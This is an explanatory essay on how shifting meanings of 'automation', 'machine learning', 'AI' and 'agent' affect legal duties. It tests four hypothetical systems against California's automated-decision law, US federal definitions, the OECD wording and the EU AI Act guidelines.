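# How shifting uses of "automation", "machine learning" and "AI" weaken safety claims and laws

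## What the words mean and how a legal duty comes to depend on one

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), a report to the state legislature, recorded no high-risk automated decision systems at the 198 state agencies that answered a survey. The department's next report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six in use. The legislature did not change the definition of "high-risk" between the two reports.

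Many laws work the way California's does. Lawmakers attach duties (to list a system, test it, or explain it to the people it affects) to a category term such as "automated decision system" or "artificial intelligence". Somebody then has to decide whether a given piece of software falls under that term. A trigger term is a defined term that a law uses in this way. The everyday words behind these definitions have no settled boundaries. Engineers, vendors, officials and journalists use them differently, and usage changes over the years. Terminology drift is a change, over time or between groups, in what a category term covers.

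### The overlapping words

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a task without a person doing each step, whatever method the machine uses. Payroll software and washing machines are both examples.

In rule-based software, a person writes each condition by hand, such as "if income is below this figure, pay that amount". A statistical model is a formula that relates inputs to an outcome, using numbers that come from data. Machine learning covers methods that set a program's behaviour by fitting it to data instead of writing every rule by hand. The last two definitions do not clearly separate statistical models from machine learning, because fitting a formula to past cases satisfies both. People who do distinguish them tend to go by size or purpose, calling a small formula that explains something "statistics" and a large one that predicts something "machine learning".

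"AI" is looser still. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the international standard on the vocabulary, has headings for both machine learning and expert systems in its chapter on the AI ecosystem, and an expert system is typically a program of hand-written rules. An engineer who follows the standard can therefore call a rule-based program AI, while an agency that runs a program fitted to data may not call it AI. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traces most of the official definitions to wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. It finds that later versions of the OECD wording made its ambiguities worse. California's and the EU's definitions of AI both derive from that wording.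 The EU's main test is inference, meaning the capacity to work out from input how to produce outputs.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system can choose its own steps towards a goal without a person specifying or approving each one. It has little to do with learning. An image classifier trained on millions of photographs has learned a great deal but has no autonomy, because it only labels the pictures people give it.

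These words describe different properties. "Automation" concerns who performs the steps, "rule-based" and "machine learning" concern where the program's behaviour comes from, and "autonomy" concerns how much the program decides on its own. A system can be high on one of these and low on another, so the words don't form a single scale from simple automation up to autonomous AI.

### Four test systems

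System A is a utility company's billing program. It reads a meter figure, multiplies it by a fixed tariff, adds a standing charge and sends the bill. No person handles an ordinary bill, so A is thoroughly automated, but none of its behaviour was learned from data and it makes no choices.

System B is a score that a benefits agency uses to choose claims for fraud investigation. It uses logistic regression, a method that turns several facts about a case into one probability. France's family-benefits offices (the Caf), which pay 13.8 million households a month, have a real counterpart. Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) sets out the formula that ranks these households for inspection. Statisticians took 12,000 randomly selected files that inspectors had checked and marked the 18% with an overpayment of at least €600 running over at least six months.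 They then fitted a formula that separates the marked files from the rest.

The calculation runs as follows. Each fact about a household carries a coefficient, a positive or negative number. The program adds the coefficients to a starting value and gets a raw score, *s*. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the raw score into a probability between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, which analyses earlier versions of the French model, explains that a raw score of 0 gives 0.5. Caf's note lists odds ratios instead of coefficients. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio is the factor by which one fact multiplies the odds. The coefficient is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The example below uses Caf's published ratios for an invented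 household. The note gives no starting value, so the one used here is an assumption. Every other variable stays at its reference level, where it adds nothing.

| Fact about the household | Odds ratio | Coefficient | Raw score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value (assumed) | | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Receives €200 to €1,400 a month in benefits | 1.8 | +0.59 | −1.91 |
| Has a child over 19 at home | 2.1 | +0.74 | −1.17 |
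| Did self-employed work in the past 24 months | 1.8 | +0.59 | −0.58 |

A raw score of −0.58 gives a probability of about 0.36. Without the three facts, the probability would have been about 0.08. Together, the three ratios raise the odds 6.8-fold but the probability less than fivefold, and changes in odds are easy to confuse with changes in probability. The reading note in Caf's *Modèle DMDE 2018*, a table for the previous version, describes an odds ratio of 1.6 as making an overpayment 1.6 times as probable. For a household that starts at a probability of 0.5, that reading would give 0.80, but the correct figure is 0.62.

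The French score predicts large overpayments, so it isn't strictly a measure of fraud either. Most of these overpayments are mistakes. In 2024, 7% of the checks that the score prompted ended in a finding of fraud.

Sources also differ on what to call the method. Lighthouse Reports describes logistic regression as "a relatively simple machine learning algorithm". In Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a press pack from the national agency above the Caf, the director of statistics calls it a statistical method. Caf's technical note says its governance rules may eventually cover AI projects. Each label is defensible. Caf keeps the formula fixed for several years after building it, so the results of later inspections don't change it during that time. When B runs, it looks up numbers in a fixed table, much as A looks up a tariff,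 but somebody set A's tariffs and a fitting procedure set B's multipliers.

System C ranks job applications with a neural network. The network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each similar to B's raw score, with a nonlinear function between layers. Training sets the weights. There may be millions of them, and no single weight has a plain meaning, unlike "child over 19" in B. A recruiter receives the ranked list and decides whom to interview.

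System D is an agent that acts for customers. It combines a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, with software that lets it read web pages, send messages and make payments. If a customer asks it to find a cheaper phone contract, it compares offers, writes to the old supplier, cancels the contract and signs up with a new supplier. Nobody wrote those steps in advance, and some settings let the system carry them out without anyone approving each one.

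A is more automated than C, because C only gives a list to a person. A and D can each complete a task with no one involved, but they differ in almost every other respect.

### From definition to duty

California's statute, as reproduced by the legal publisher Justia in its *2024 California Code* (2024), has the usual structure of a definition, a risk category and a duty. An "automated decision system" must be software based on at least one of "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". It must also produce a simple result such as a score, assist or replace discretionary human decisions, and materially affect people. A system is high-risk if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect, including on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The Department of Technology must list every high-risk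 system with its purpose, the alternatives to it, any research on how well it works, the data it uses and the measures in place against inaccurate or biased decisions.

The order matters because a system that falls outside the definition is never assessed for risk under the law, however much it affects people. In 2024, California legislators were adding a definition of AI to the state code. *AB 2885* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that the choice of which technologies count as AI "will define the scope of California's regulatory efforts".

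Suppose state agencies ran all four test systems. A falls outside the definition because a fixed tariff comes from neither data nor AI, and billing involves no discretion. B easily meets the definition, which lists both "statistical modeling" and "machine learning", so the dispute over which label fits B makes no difference. B also counts as high-risk, since losing a benefit is a significant effect. C meets the definition too. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers nearly the same case, in which generative AI scores résumés for a state employee who relies on the score, and concludes that the agency should report it.

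D is the hard case, and a lawyer could argue it either way. It plainly uses AI, but it produces a cancelled contract and a new one, which it would be odd to call a "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The discretion it replaces also belongs to the customer. D has the most freedom to act of these systems but fits the definition worst, because the drafters had scoring tools in mind.

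A legal duty can depend on an ordinary word such as "decision". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, the family-benefits agency has argued that Article 22 does not apply because calculating a risk score is not a "decision". The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and its allies reply in their *Mémoire en observations* (2026) that the score determines in practice whom inspectors check. They quote minutes of the agency's own ethics committee, according to which inspectors check almost every file in the top 1% of scores. If the agency is right, millions of households lose this safeguard, regardless of how the score is calculated.

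### How a trigger term fails

A definition based on technique can miss harmful systems. In the second California survey, the state's health-care access department withdrew its funding portal, partly on the ground that the portal uses no machine learning, statistical modeling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. The department gave other reasons too, including that the portal materially affects no natural person, and the portal may be harmless. But the reasoning about technique would apply equally to a rule-based program that cut off thousands of families because someone mistyped a threshold.

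The same definition can also cover software that nobody worries about. "Data analytics" that issues a "classification" fairly describes a spam filter, so California's drafters excluded spam filters by name, along with firewalls, calculators and databases. But a list of exceptions can't name every harmless tool. The state's stem-cell agency reported a cybersecurity monitoring service as high-risk, and the Department of Finance reported a tool for analysing bills. Both later withdrew the entries with the Department of Technology's agreement. Two such entries do little harm, but a regulator with thousands would struggle to find the ones that matter.

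The regulated party often decides for itself whether the trigger term covers its system, which is called self-classification. In California, each agency makes this decision, and the Department of Technology's guidance refers anyone unsure what the statute means to their own legal counsel. An agency that answers "no" avoids having to report. According to CalMatters' news report on the reversal, *California admits using high-risk AI*, the corrections department reported nothing in the first year, although it had used COMPAS, a questionnaire-based tool for assessing prisoners, for at least a decade. The Department of Technology attributed the longer second list to closer checking of the answers, including meetings with agencies.

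Relabelling is when a seller describes an unchanged product by another category word to gain sales or avoid a duty. The vendor of system B could print "AI-powered" in its brochure and write "statistical method" in its reply to a regulator, and the French labels suggest that it could defend both. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, did something close to this. Sun and colleagues recount that when regulators objected to its system on privacy grounds, the company answered that the recognition algorithm was separate from the database of face data and was therefore a neutral model. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute that split mainly to differences in privacy law, so the company may have gained little from the redescription.

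The last failure concerns safety claims, meaning statements that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with the evidence offered for them. Evidence that suits one kind of system may be worthless for another with the same label. An auditor who checks every line of a tariff table learns whether A bills correctly. The same check on C's code shows only that the multiplications work, because the ranking depends on the weights. Finding out whether the weights rank people sensibly requires tests on actual applications. California's inventory contains a milder mismatch. Under the heading for research on the use of COMPAS, the corrections department cited a RAND Corporation report on risk assessment tools in prisons generally, which does not directly compare COMPAS with other tools. The department also says it periodically commissions independent validation studies, and anyone judging COMPAS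 would need to ask for those.

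## Working out what a label meant when the rule was written

US courts usually give an undefined word in a statute the ordinary meaning it had when the legislature passed the law. In *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court interpreted the phrase "contracts of employment" in an arbitration act of 1925. Today the phrase suggests employees only. The justices looked at dictionaries, statutes and court decisions from the period and found that the phrase then covered almost any agreement to do work. A truck driver who worked as an independent contractor could therefore keep his pay claim in court.

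"AI" should be treated the same way, and its usage has changed faster. Anyone applying a rule that contains the word needs to know when the drafters wrote their definition and which older text they copied it from. Officials may also have published a later interpretation, which can change how the rule applies even if its wording stays the same.

### What "AI" covered, from 1955 to the 2020s

The term "artificial intelligence" came into use through *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It suggested that ten people spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Its topics included "neuron nets" (neural networks), the amount of calculation a problem needs, and the role of randomness in creative thinking. The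 proposal defined the field by its goal of simulating intelligence and left the method open, so the field included both networks that learned and programs of hand-written rules. SAILDART's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a recollection from McCarthy's files, traces earlier ideas about thinking machines as far back as religion.

By the 1980s, "AI" in business mostly meant expert systems. Engineers interviewed a specialist and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules, and a general-purpose program chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to suggest antibiotics for infections, using several hundred such rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, which had thousands, to work out the parts for each customer's order. People wrote and updated the rules in both systems. Someone who signed a contract for "AI software"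 in 1985 would have expected hand-written rules. Today, the US government's working definition of AI excludes programs that work this way.

Expert systems proved costly to maintain, and the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Funders lost interest, and some researchers stopped using the term "artificial intelligence". John Markoff of the *New York Times* wrote in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided it for fear of looking like dreamers. Many called their work "machine learning" instead. In 1998 the University of Edinburgh merged its Department of Artificial Intelligence into a new School of Informatics. We can therefore infer little about what drafters in this period had in mind from the fact that a text doesn't mention AI. The EU's 1995 data-protection directive, the forerunner of the GDPR, restricted decisions based solely on automated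 processing and never mentioned AI.

The word "AI" returned after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues start their literature search in that year because they treat it as the beginning of modern deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Companies and journalists came to say "AI" where researchers still said "machine learning". After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, legislators began changing their definitions to cover software that writes text and makes images. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft laws, traces much of the current wording to that moment.

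### Does a method lose the name once it works?

The "AI effect" is the claim that people stop calling a method AI once it becomes routine. The usual source is Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said he had been misquoted, and that he had described intelligence, not AI, as whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter's version turned a remark about how people protect their idea of the human mind into a claim about a label. The Dartmouth wording has a similar effect, because a problem stops being "now reserved for humans" once a machine solves it.

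Route-finding fits the claim well. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published the A* search method in 1968, while working on a mobile robot, and few drivers now think of satellite navigation as AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 excludes from its definition of "AI system" any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as word processors and map navigation. Congress therefore accepted that a map app contains AI but still kept it outside the legal term. The White House budget office, OMB, quotes the Act in its 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI.

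Other methods fit the supposed pattern badly. Most offices stopped calling expert systems AI, and vendors now sell much the same technique as "business rules", but ISO/IEC kept expert systems in its AI vocabulary. Neural networks were on the Dartmouth list, fell out of favour, and came back as "deep learning". They are now about as routine as any software, yet they are what most people mean by AI. Logistic regression, the method behind system B, reverses the pattern, because statisticians had used it routinely for decades before anyone called it AI.

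Funding and fashion seem to matter at least as much as familiarity, so the AI effect is a poor guide for dating a text. The documents its drafters copied are a much better guide.

The meaning of "agent" has changed faster than that of "AI". The standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent as anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Sun and colleagues show that the OECD's expert group borrowed this framework in 2019 and used "AI system" and "intelligent agent" interchangeably. System C, the network that ranks job applications, would have counted as an agent under that usage.

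Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe a narrower present-day meaning of "agent". An agent breaks a goal into steps, uses outside tools such as databases and payment services, and carries out the steps without a person approving each one. It also changes things outside itself and adjusts its plan to the results. Among the test systems, only D does this. The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues think this is deliberate because an agent already meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. A 2019 contract clause on "intelligent agents" may therefore cover many more systems than a 2026 clause on "AI agents", even leaving aside vendors' loose use of the word in advertising.

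### How the official definitions changed

Congress put the first US statutory definition of AI into section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, sets out its five parts:

1. systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that learn from data;
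2. systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, thought, learning, communication or physical action;
3. systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks and "cognitive architectures";
4. techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task";
5. systems designed to act rationally, including "an intelligent software agent".

The list is still in force, and it is open-ended because the section says that AI "includes" these things. As the Congressional Research Service (2018) noted, Congress also directed the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition of AI by August 2019, which suggests that it did not consider its own list final.

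Dalton says the definition is broad because the Defense Department wanted to coordinate a huge organisation and justify spending on AI, and a wide definition lets more programmes qualify. That breadth also makes AI washing (overstating AI's role in a product or business) easier, because ordinary automation can fit under part 4.

OMB's 2025 memorandum later applied the section 238(g) definition to federal agencies generally. It requires, among other things, testing and impact assessments before an agency uses AI for high-impact purposes, so a wide definition now gives agencies more work rather than more money. OMB tells agencies to exclude robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a clerk's routine steps, and any system whose behaviour comes only from "human-defined rules". It also tells them that no system is too simple to qualify, however few parameters its model has.

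Neither instruction is in the 2018 text. The exclusion of rules is also hard to reconcile with part 3, because some cognitive architectures (programs modelled on human thought) rely heavily on hand-written rules. Agency officials have to follow the memorandum, but a court would be freer, because US judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. Dalton reports no significant judicial interpretation of section 238(g) so far.

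The OECD's first definition, adopted in May 2019, described an AI system as a "machine-based system" that could pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Unlike section 238(g), it required people to define the objectives, made no comparisons with human thought and named no techniques.

Congress copied most of that sentence into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The version in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) chapter defines AI using the word "means", which makes the list closed, and it adds three functions. AI systems perceive environments, abstract what they perceive into models by analysis "in an automated manner", and use those models to work out options. These functions come from the OECD expert group's 2019 paper, but in the passage that Sun and colleagues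 quote, the abstracting could happen "manually or automatically". Congress kept only the automatic kind. An expert system like MYCIN, whose rules people wrote by hand, fits the expert group's description but is hard to fit within the Act's.

ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard published in July 2022, defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for human-defined objectives. The definition included "content" four months before ChatGPT's release, and "such as" leaves the list of outputs open. Christine Custis, a contributor to the handbook by Adams and colleagues, thinks the change from "machine-based" to "engineered" may leave more room for the people who form part of a system.

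The vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 is also changing. ISO/IEC has drafted an amendment with terms for generative AI, and the European version of that amendment is planned for publication in March 2027. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025. A contract that cites "ISO/IEC 22989:2022" normally keeps the 2022 vocabulary, while one that cites the standard without a year normally includes later amendments.

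OECD countries revised their own definition in November 2023.

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Removes the requirement that a person define the objective, and admits goals that a system picks up in training |
| "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" | Adds a test of how the system arrives at its output |
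| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Adds content and opens the list |
| "influencing" | "that can influence" | Makes the ability to influence enough |
| "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | Stops implying that virtual environments are unreal |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Adds adaptiveness, and makes clear that the comparison is between systems |

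The OECD gives ChatGPT as an example of a system with implicit objectives, because ChatGPT acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback. The OECD describes "content" as a clarification because it considers text and images technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher who analyses the revision for Adams and colleagues, objects that the new wording removes the people who build these systems and makes AI sound as if it exists apart from them.

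The verb "infers" has caused the most trouble. Mitchell argues that it excludes systems that people have long called AI, such as the scripted chatbot ELIZA, the rule-based translator SYSTRAN and the chess computer Deep Blue. It also includes weather forecasting from physics equations, which few people call AI. In the same handbook, Rumman Chowdhury concludes that Colorado's 2024 AI act, which uses the same verb, covers rule-based systems.

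The OECD's own explanation supports Chowdhury. Under that explanation, a system infers when it computes an output by passing its input, which can include rules, through one or more models and algorithms. The definition would then cover ELIZA again, but multiplying a meter reading by a tariff would also start to look like inference. The EU AI Act uses the same verb, so it has the same problem.

### The four test systems under each text

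The table applies the wording of each text to the billing program (A), the fraud score (B), the applicant ranking (C) and the customer's agent (D). "Doubtful" means that a competent lawyer could argue the point either way.

| Text | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g), 2018 | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, 2019 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
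| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 238(g) as OMB reads it, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether System A counts as AI under section 238(g), because clerks once did its arithmetic in their heads, which arguably makes billing a "cognitive task" under part 4. Under the OECD's 2019 text and the ISO/IEC standard, the answer depends on whether a bill is a "decision" when the program had no options to choose between. Under the OECD's 2023 text, it depends on what "infers" means. System A probably falls outside all of these definitions, since none of the drafters set out to cover fixed arithmetic, but that argument has to rest on their purpose because the wording is inconclusive. The wording of the 2020 Act does exclude System A, because the system has no model produced by automated analysis.

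Whether System B counts as AI under section 238(g) is also doubtful, but for a different reason. Choosing files to inspect is clearly mental work, but part 4 sets no threshold for when a formula "approximates" it. Dalton thinks basic statistical models could arguably qualify. OMB resolves the doubt for federal agencies by instructing them that no model is too simple to count.

The phrase "in an automated manner" makes the 2020 Act hard to apply to B. A computer calculated B's multipliers, but statisticians may have chosen the variables and income bands themselves, and a lawyer could argue that they did most of the abstracting. Fitting the formula by computer is probably enough to meet the definition. B's owner could also accidentally come close to conceding that B is AI under the Act by calling it machine learning, which the U.S. Code defines as "an application of artificial intelligence".

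If B's fixed multipliers meant that it did no abstracting in use, the same would be true of C and most language models, whose weights are also usually fixed after training. The Act would then cover almost nothing that people now call AI.

System D passes every test, although it was the worst fit for California's definition of a decision system. Nathan Walker, who writes on the 2020 Act for Adams and colleagues, warns that the phrase "human-defined objectives" suits agents badly because developers increasingly design them to set their own aims. D's customer names the goal, a cheaper phone contract, so Walker's concern would matter only if D began to pursue something nobody had asked for.

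### Whether law should use the word at all

Some scholars conclude that legislators should stop relying on the term "AI". Jonas Schuett argued in *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023) that no existing definition of AI meets the requirements of a good legal definition, and that lawmakers should instead name the particular techniques, uses and capabilities that create a risk. Nicholas Garcia argues more mildly, in the closing essay of the handbook by Adams and colleagues, that a law can often prohibit a harm regardless of what caused it, since discrimination, unsafe products and deception all existed before AI.

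Garcia also points out that statutes built around a technology tend to preserve the version of it that legislators knew. Early US telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, and regulators later struggled to classify data networks that split messages into packets. Garcia still accepts that in many contexts drafters can't avoid defining AI.

There is some evidence that laws last longer when they don't rely on the term "AI". Adams and colleagues observe that the OECD had to revise its text after generative AI arrived, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US bill that covers automated decision systems whatever their technique, needed no change. But Congress never passed that bill, so no company has had a reason to look for gaps in it. The EU's rule on automated decisions is a tougher test, since a version of it has been in force since the 1990s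 and has not been updated for any of the several generations of software it has outlasted. Leaving out "AI" avoids disputes over what counts as AI, but it has shifted them to the rule's other words, as in the French case over whether calculating a risk score is a "decision".

The case for a common definition is mostly practical. The OECD argues that governments need a definition of AI to regulate it, and that a shared one lets different countries' rules work together. Companies that sell in many countries gain most, because they can classify a product once. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended the OECD definition in comments on a South Korean bill in 2023. Walker reports wide industry support for that definition, whereas Mitchell knows of no practitioners in industry who use it. Both can be right, since the people who lobby on legislation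 seldom build the systems.

The OECD did not write its definition to carry legal duties. According to the memorandum explaining the revision (OECD, 2024), the definition is meant only to establish what counts as an AI system for a non-binding recommendation. Sun and colleagues add that the OECD intentionally left liability to each country's own rules.

The definitions also match only if every legislature copies the same version of the OECD text. The 2020 Act still has the 2019 wording, and Colorado took the 2023 wording without the sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. A legislature could keep up by referring to the OECD definition as amended from time to time, but the scope of its law would then change without a domestic vote whenever OECD countries agreed on new wording.

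## Deciding whether a system is AI under the EU AI Act

The OECD wrote its 2023 definition of an "AI system" for a non-binding recommendation, and the EU put nearly the same words into Article 3(1) of the AI Act, a regulation that carries fines. According to Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, a company can be fined up to 7% of its annual worldwide turnover for using AI in a prohibited way and up to 3% for breaching the duties for high-risk systems. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. None of these rules apply to software that falls outside the definition.

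### How the drafters reached the final wording

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it defined AI by technique. Software counted if it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions and its developers had used at least one method from a list in an annex. The list covered machine learning; "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", including expert systems; and statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The Commission wanted the definition to last, so it proposed to keep the power to update the list itself. System B, the fraud score, would have counted as AI whether people called its logistic regression statistics or machine learning.

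A great deal of ordinary software would also have been in scope, and industry groups objected. The Council, which represents member states' governments, shared the concern. In December 2022 it agreed a text that dropped the statistical group. Under that text, a system had to infer how to reach its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Council also added a recital to exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. A recital is an explanatory paragraph that guides courts but creates no duties of its own.

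The European Parliament deleted the list in June 2023 and took most of its definition from the OECD, a choice the centre-right European People's Party had favoured. Parliament's text did not require a system to make inferences. A machine-based system with some autonomy counted as AI if it generated outputs that influenced its surroundings. Read literally, this definition covers the billing program, system A.

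Negotiators for the three institutions reached agreement in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition of AI. Article 3(1) follows the revised OECD wording closely. The Council's concerns went into recital 12, which keeps the Council's exclusion of human-written rules and lists the Council's two families of technique as the ones that enable inference.

| Text | What made software AI | System B |
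|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | A technique from the list | In scope |
| Council, December 2022 | Inference by machine learning or by logic- and knowledge-based approaches | In scope only if logistic regression is machine learning |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Some autonomy, and outputs that influence an environment | In scope |
| Final Act, 2024 | Inference, with the techniques named only in recital 12 | Disputed |

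The compromise left a contradiction in Recital 12, which excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" but includes approaches that work from "encoded knowledge", which people usually encode as rules. Data Protection Report attributes much of the later confusion to this contradiction.

### Why inference does most of the work

The Act requires the European Commission to explain the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The Commission published a first version of its explanation in February 2025 and adopted the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 29 July. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission divides the definition into seven elements.

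| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | No software |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Tools that a person works by hand throughout |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, since "may" makes it optional |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Almost nothing |
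| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Programs that only follow human-written rules, and whatever else the Commission exempts |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Very little |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Very little, since data flows count as an environment |

The autonomy element is not demanding, because the Commission accepts a system that needs a person to type in the input if it then generates the output by itself. The law firm Linklaters objects in *EU*, its commentary on the guidelines, that most programs run automatically once written, and gives Microsoft Word as an example. The element on outputs is not much stricter, because the Commission acknowledges that software without AI also makes predictions and recommendations.

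The remaining condition is inference, which the Commission calls indispensable. Inference can mean working out an output from an input when a program is in use, which every useful program does. It can also mean deriving the model itself from data or encoded knowledge when developers are building the system. The Commission gives most weight to the building phase, and recital 12 supports this by referring to a capability "to derive models or algorithms". System C can therefore meet this condition despite its fixed weights, because training set them before anyone used the system.

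This approach is better than the OECD's explanation, under which multiplying a meter reading by a tariff seems to count as inference. But the Commission does not apply it consistently. When discussing autonomy, it describes the capacity to infer as simply the capacity to generate outputs, which a billing program also has.

### Where the examples collide

The Commission then leaves out some systems that do infer, but only "in a narrow manner". It gives four groups:

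- systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as a model that speeds up a weather simulation;
- basic data processing, such as a database query or a sales dashboard;
- classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that find a good enough answer quickly;
- simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Several of these exclusions sit badly beside systems that the Commission counts as AI elsewhere in the same document.

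| Counted as AI | Left out |
|---|---|
| Early expert systems for medical diagnosis (paragraph 39) | "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" (paragraph 55) |
| Search and optimisation methods (paragraph 39) | A chess program that searches through possible moves (paragraph 48), and systems for improving optimisation (paragraph 42) |
| Applying predefined rules by sorting, searching and matching (paragraph 39) | Sorting and filtering a database by fixed rules (paragraph 46) |
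| Fraud detection trained on labelled transactions (paragraph 34) | Machine learning that performs no better than a "basic statistical learning rule" (paragraph 49) |

The chess program uses minimax, which looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always choose the best reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that people wrote. Minimax is a search method that applies predefined rules, so the program fits both paragraph 39 and paragraph 48. This overlap may be partly due to the drafting, because the examples in paragraph 39 closely follow the Commission's 2021 list, including the search and optimisation methods that the Council had removed.

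The word "certain" in paragraph 55 allows for medical expert systems of both kinds, but the Commission gives no test for telling them apart. One possible test is the program's design, since classic expert systems have a separate engine for chaining their rules. Suppose a benefits agency gave such an engine two rules:

1. A household with self-employed work and an adult child at home has an unstable income.
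2. A household that has an unstable income and receives more than €200 a month goes on the inspection list.

The engine combines the rules and puts some households on the list. It has reasoned from encoded knowledge, so paragraph 39 suggests that it is AI. A programmer could replace the engine with one line of code that checks for self-employed work, an adult child and more than €200 a month. That version follows fixed human-programmed rules, so paragraph 46 suggests that it isn't AI. Both programs select the same households. If the classification depends on the design, an agency can take its software outside the Act by rewriting it, without changing anything for the people it inspects. A court might refuse to accept the rewrite, but the guidelines wouldn't help it explain why.

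The EU and the US can differ widely on what counts as AI. The medical program MYCIN fits the description in paragraph 39 almost perfectly, but the US budget office's instructions to federal agencies would exclude it.

The Commission also treats use "in consolidated manner for many years" as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), calls this reasoning "bizarre" and argues that length of use should be irrelevant. ICCL was criticising the February version, but the Commission kept the sentence. Taken seriously, the test would also exclude the early medical expert systems that paragraph 39 includes, since they date from the 1970s.

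Data Protection Report suggests a possible justification, that the Act targets new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. That might explain a preference for old methods in general, but it helps little in judging a particular score, because a method can be decades old while the data, the purpose and the people affected are all new.

### System A and the Bulgarian cases

System A runs on a machine, has an objective and sends out bills that affect people. It probably also meets the Commission's low standard for autonomy. It does not meet the inference requirement, because a person set the tariff and wrote the formula, and the program only does that arithmetic. Recital 12 and paragraph 46 both exclude it. A is therefore not an AI system under the Act. This conclusion is more certain than it would be under the OECD definition, which has no equivalent of recital 12.

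Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian case in which the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Yettel's automatic calculation of fees was an automated decision-making system under Article 86(1). That article gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The customer would have to show that the billing program is an AI system and that its use is high-risk, but the Act does not list phone billing as a high-risk use.

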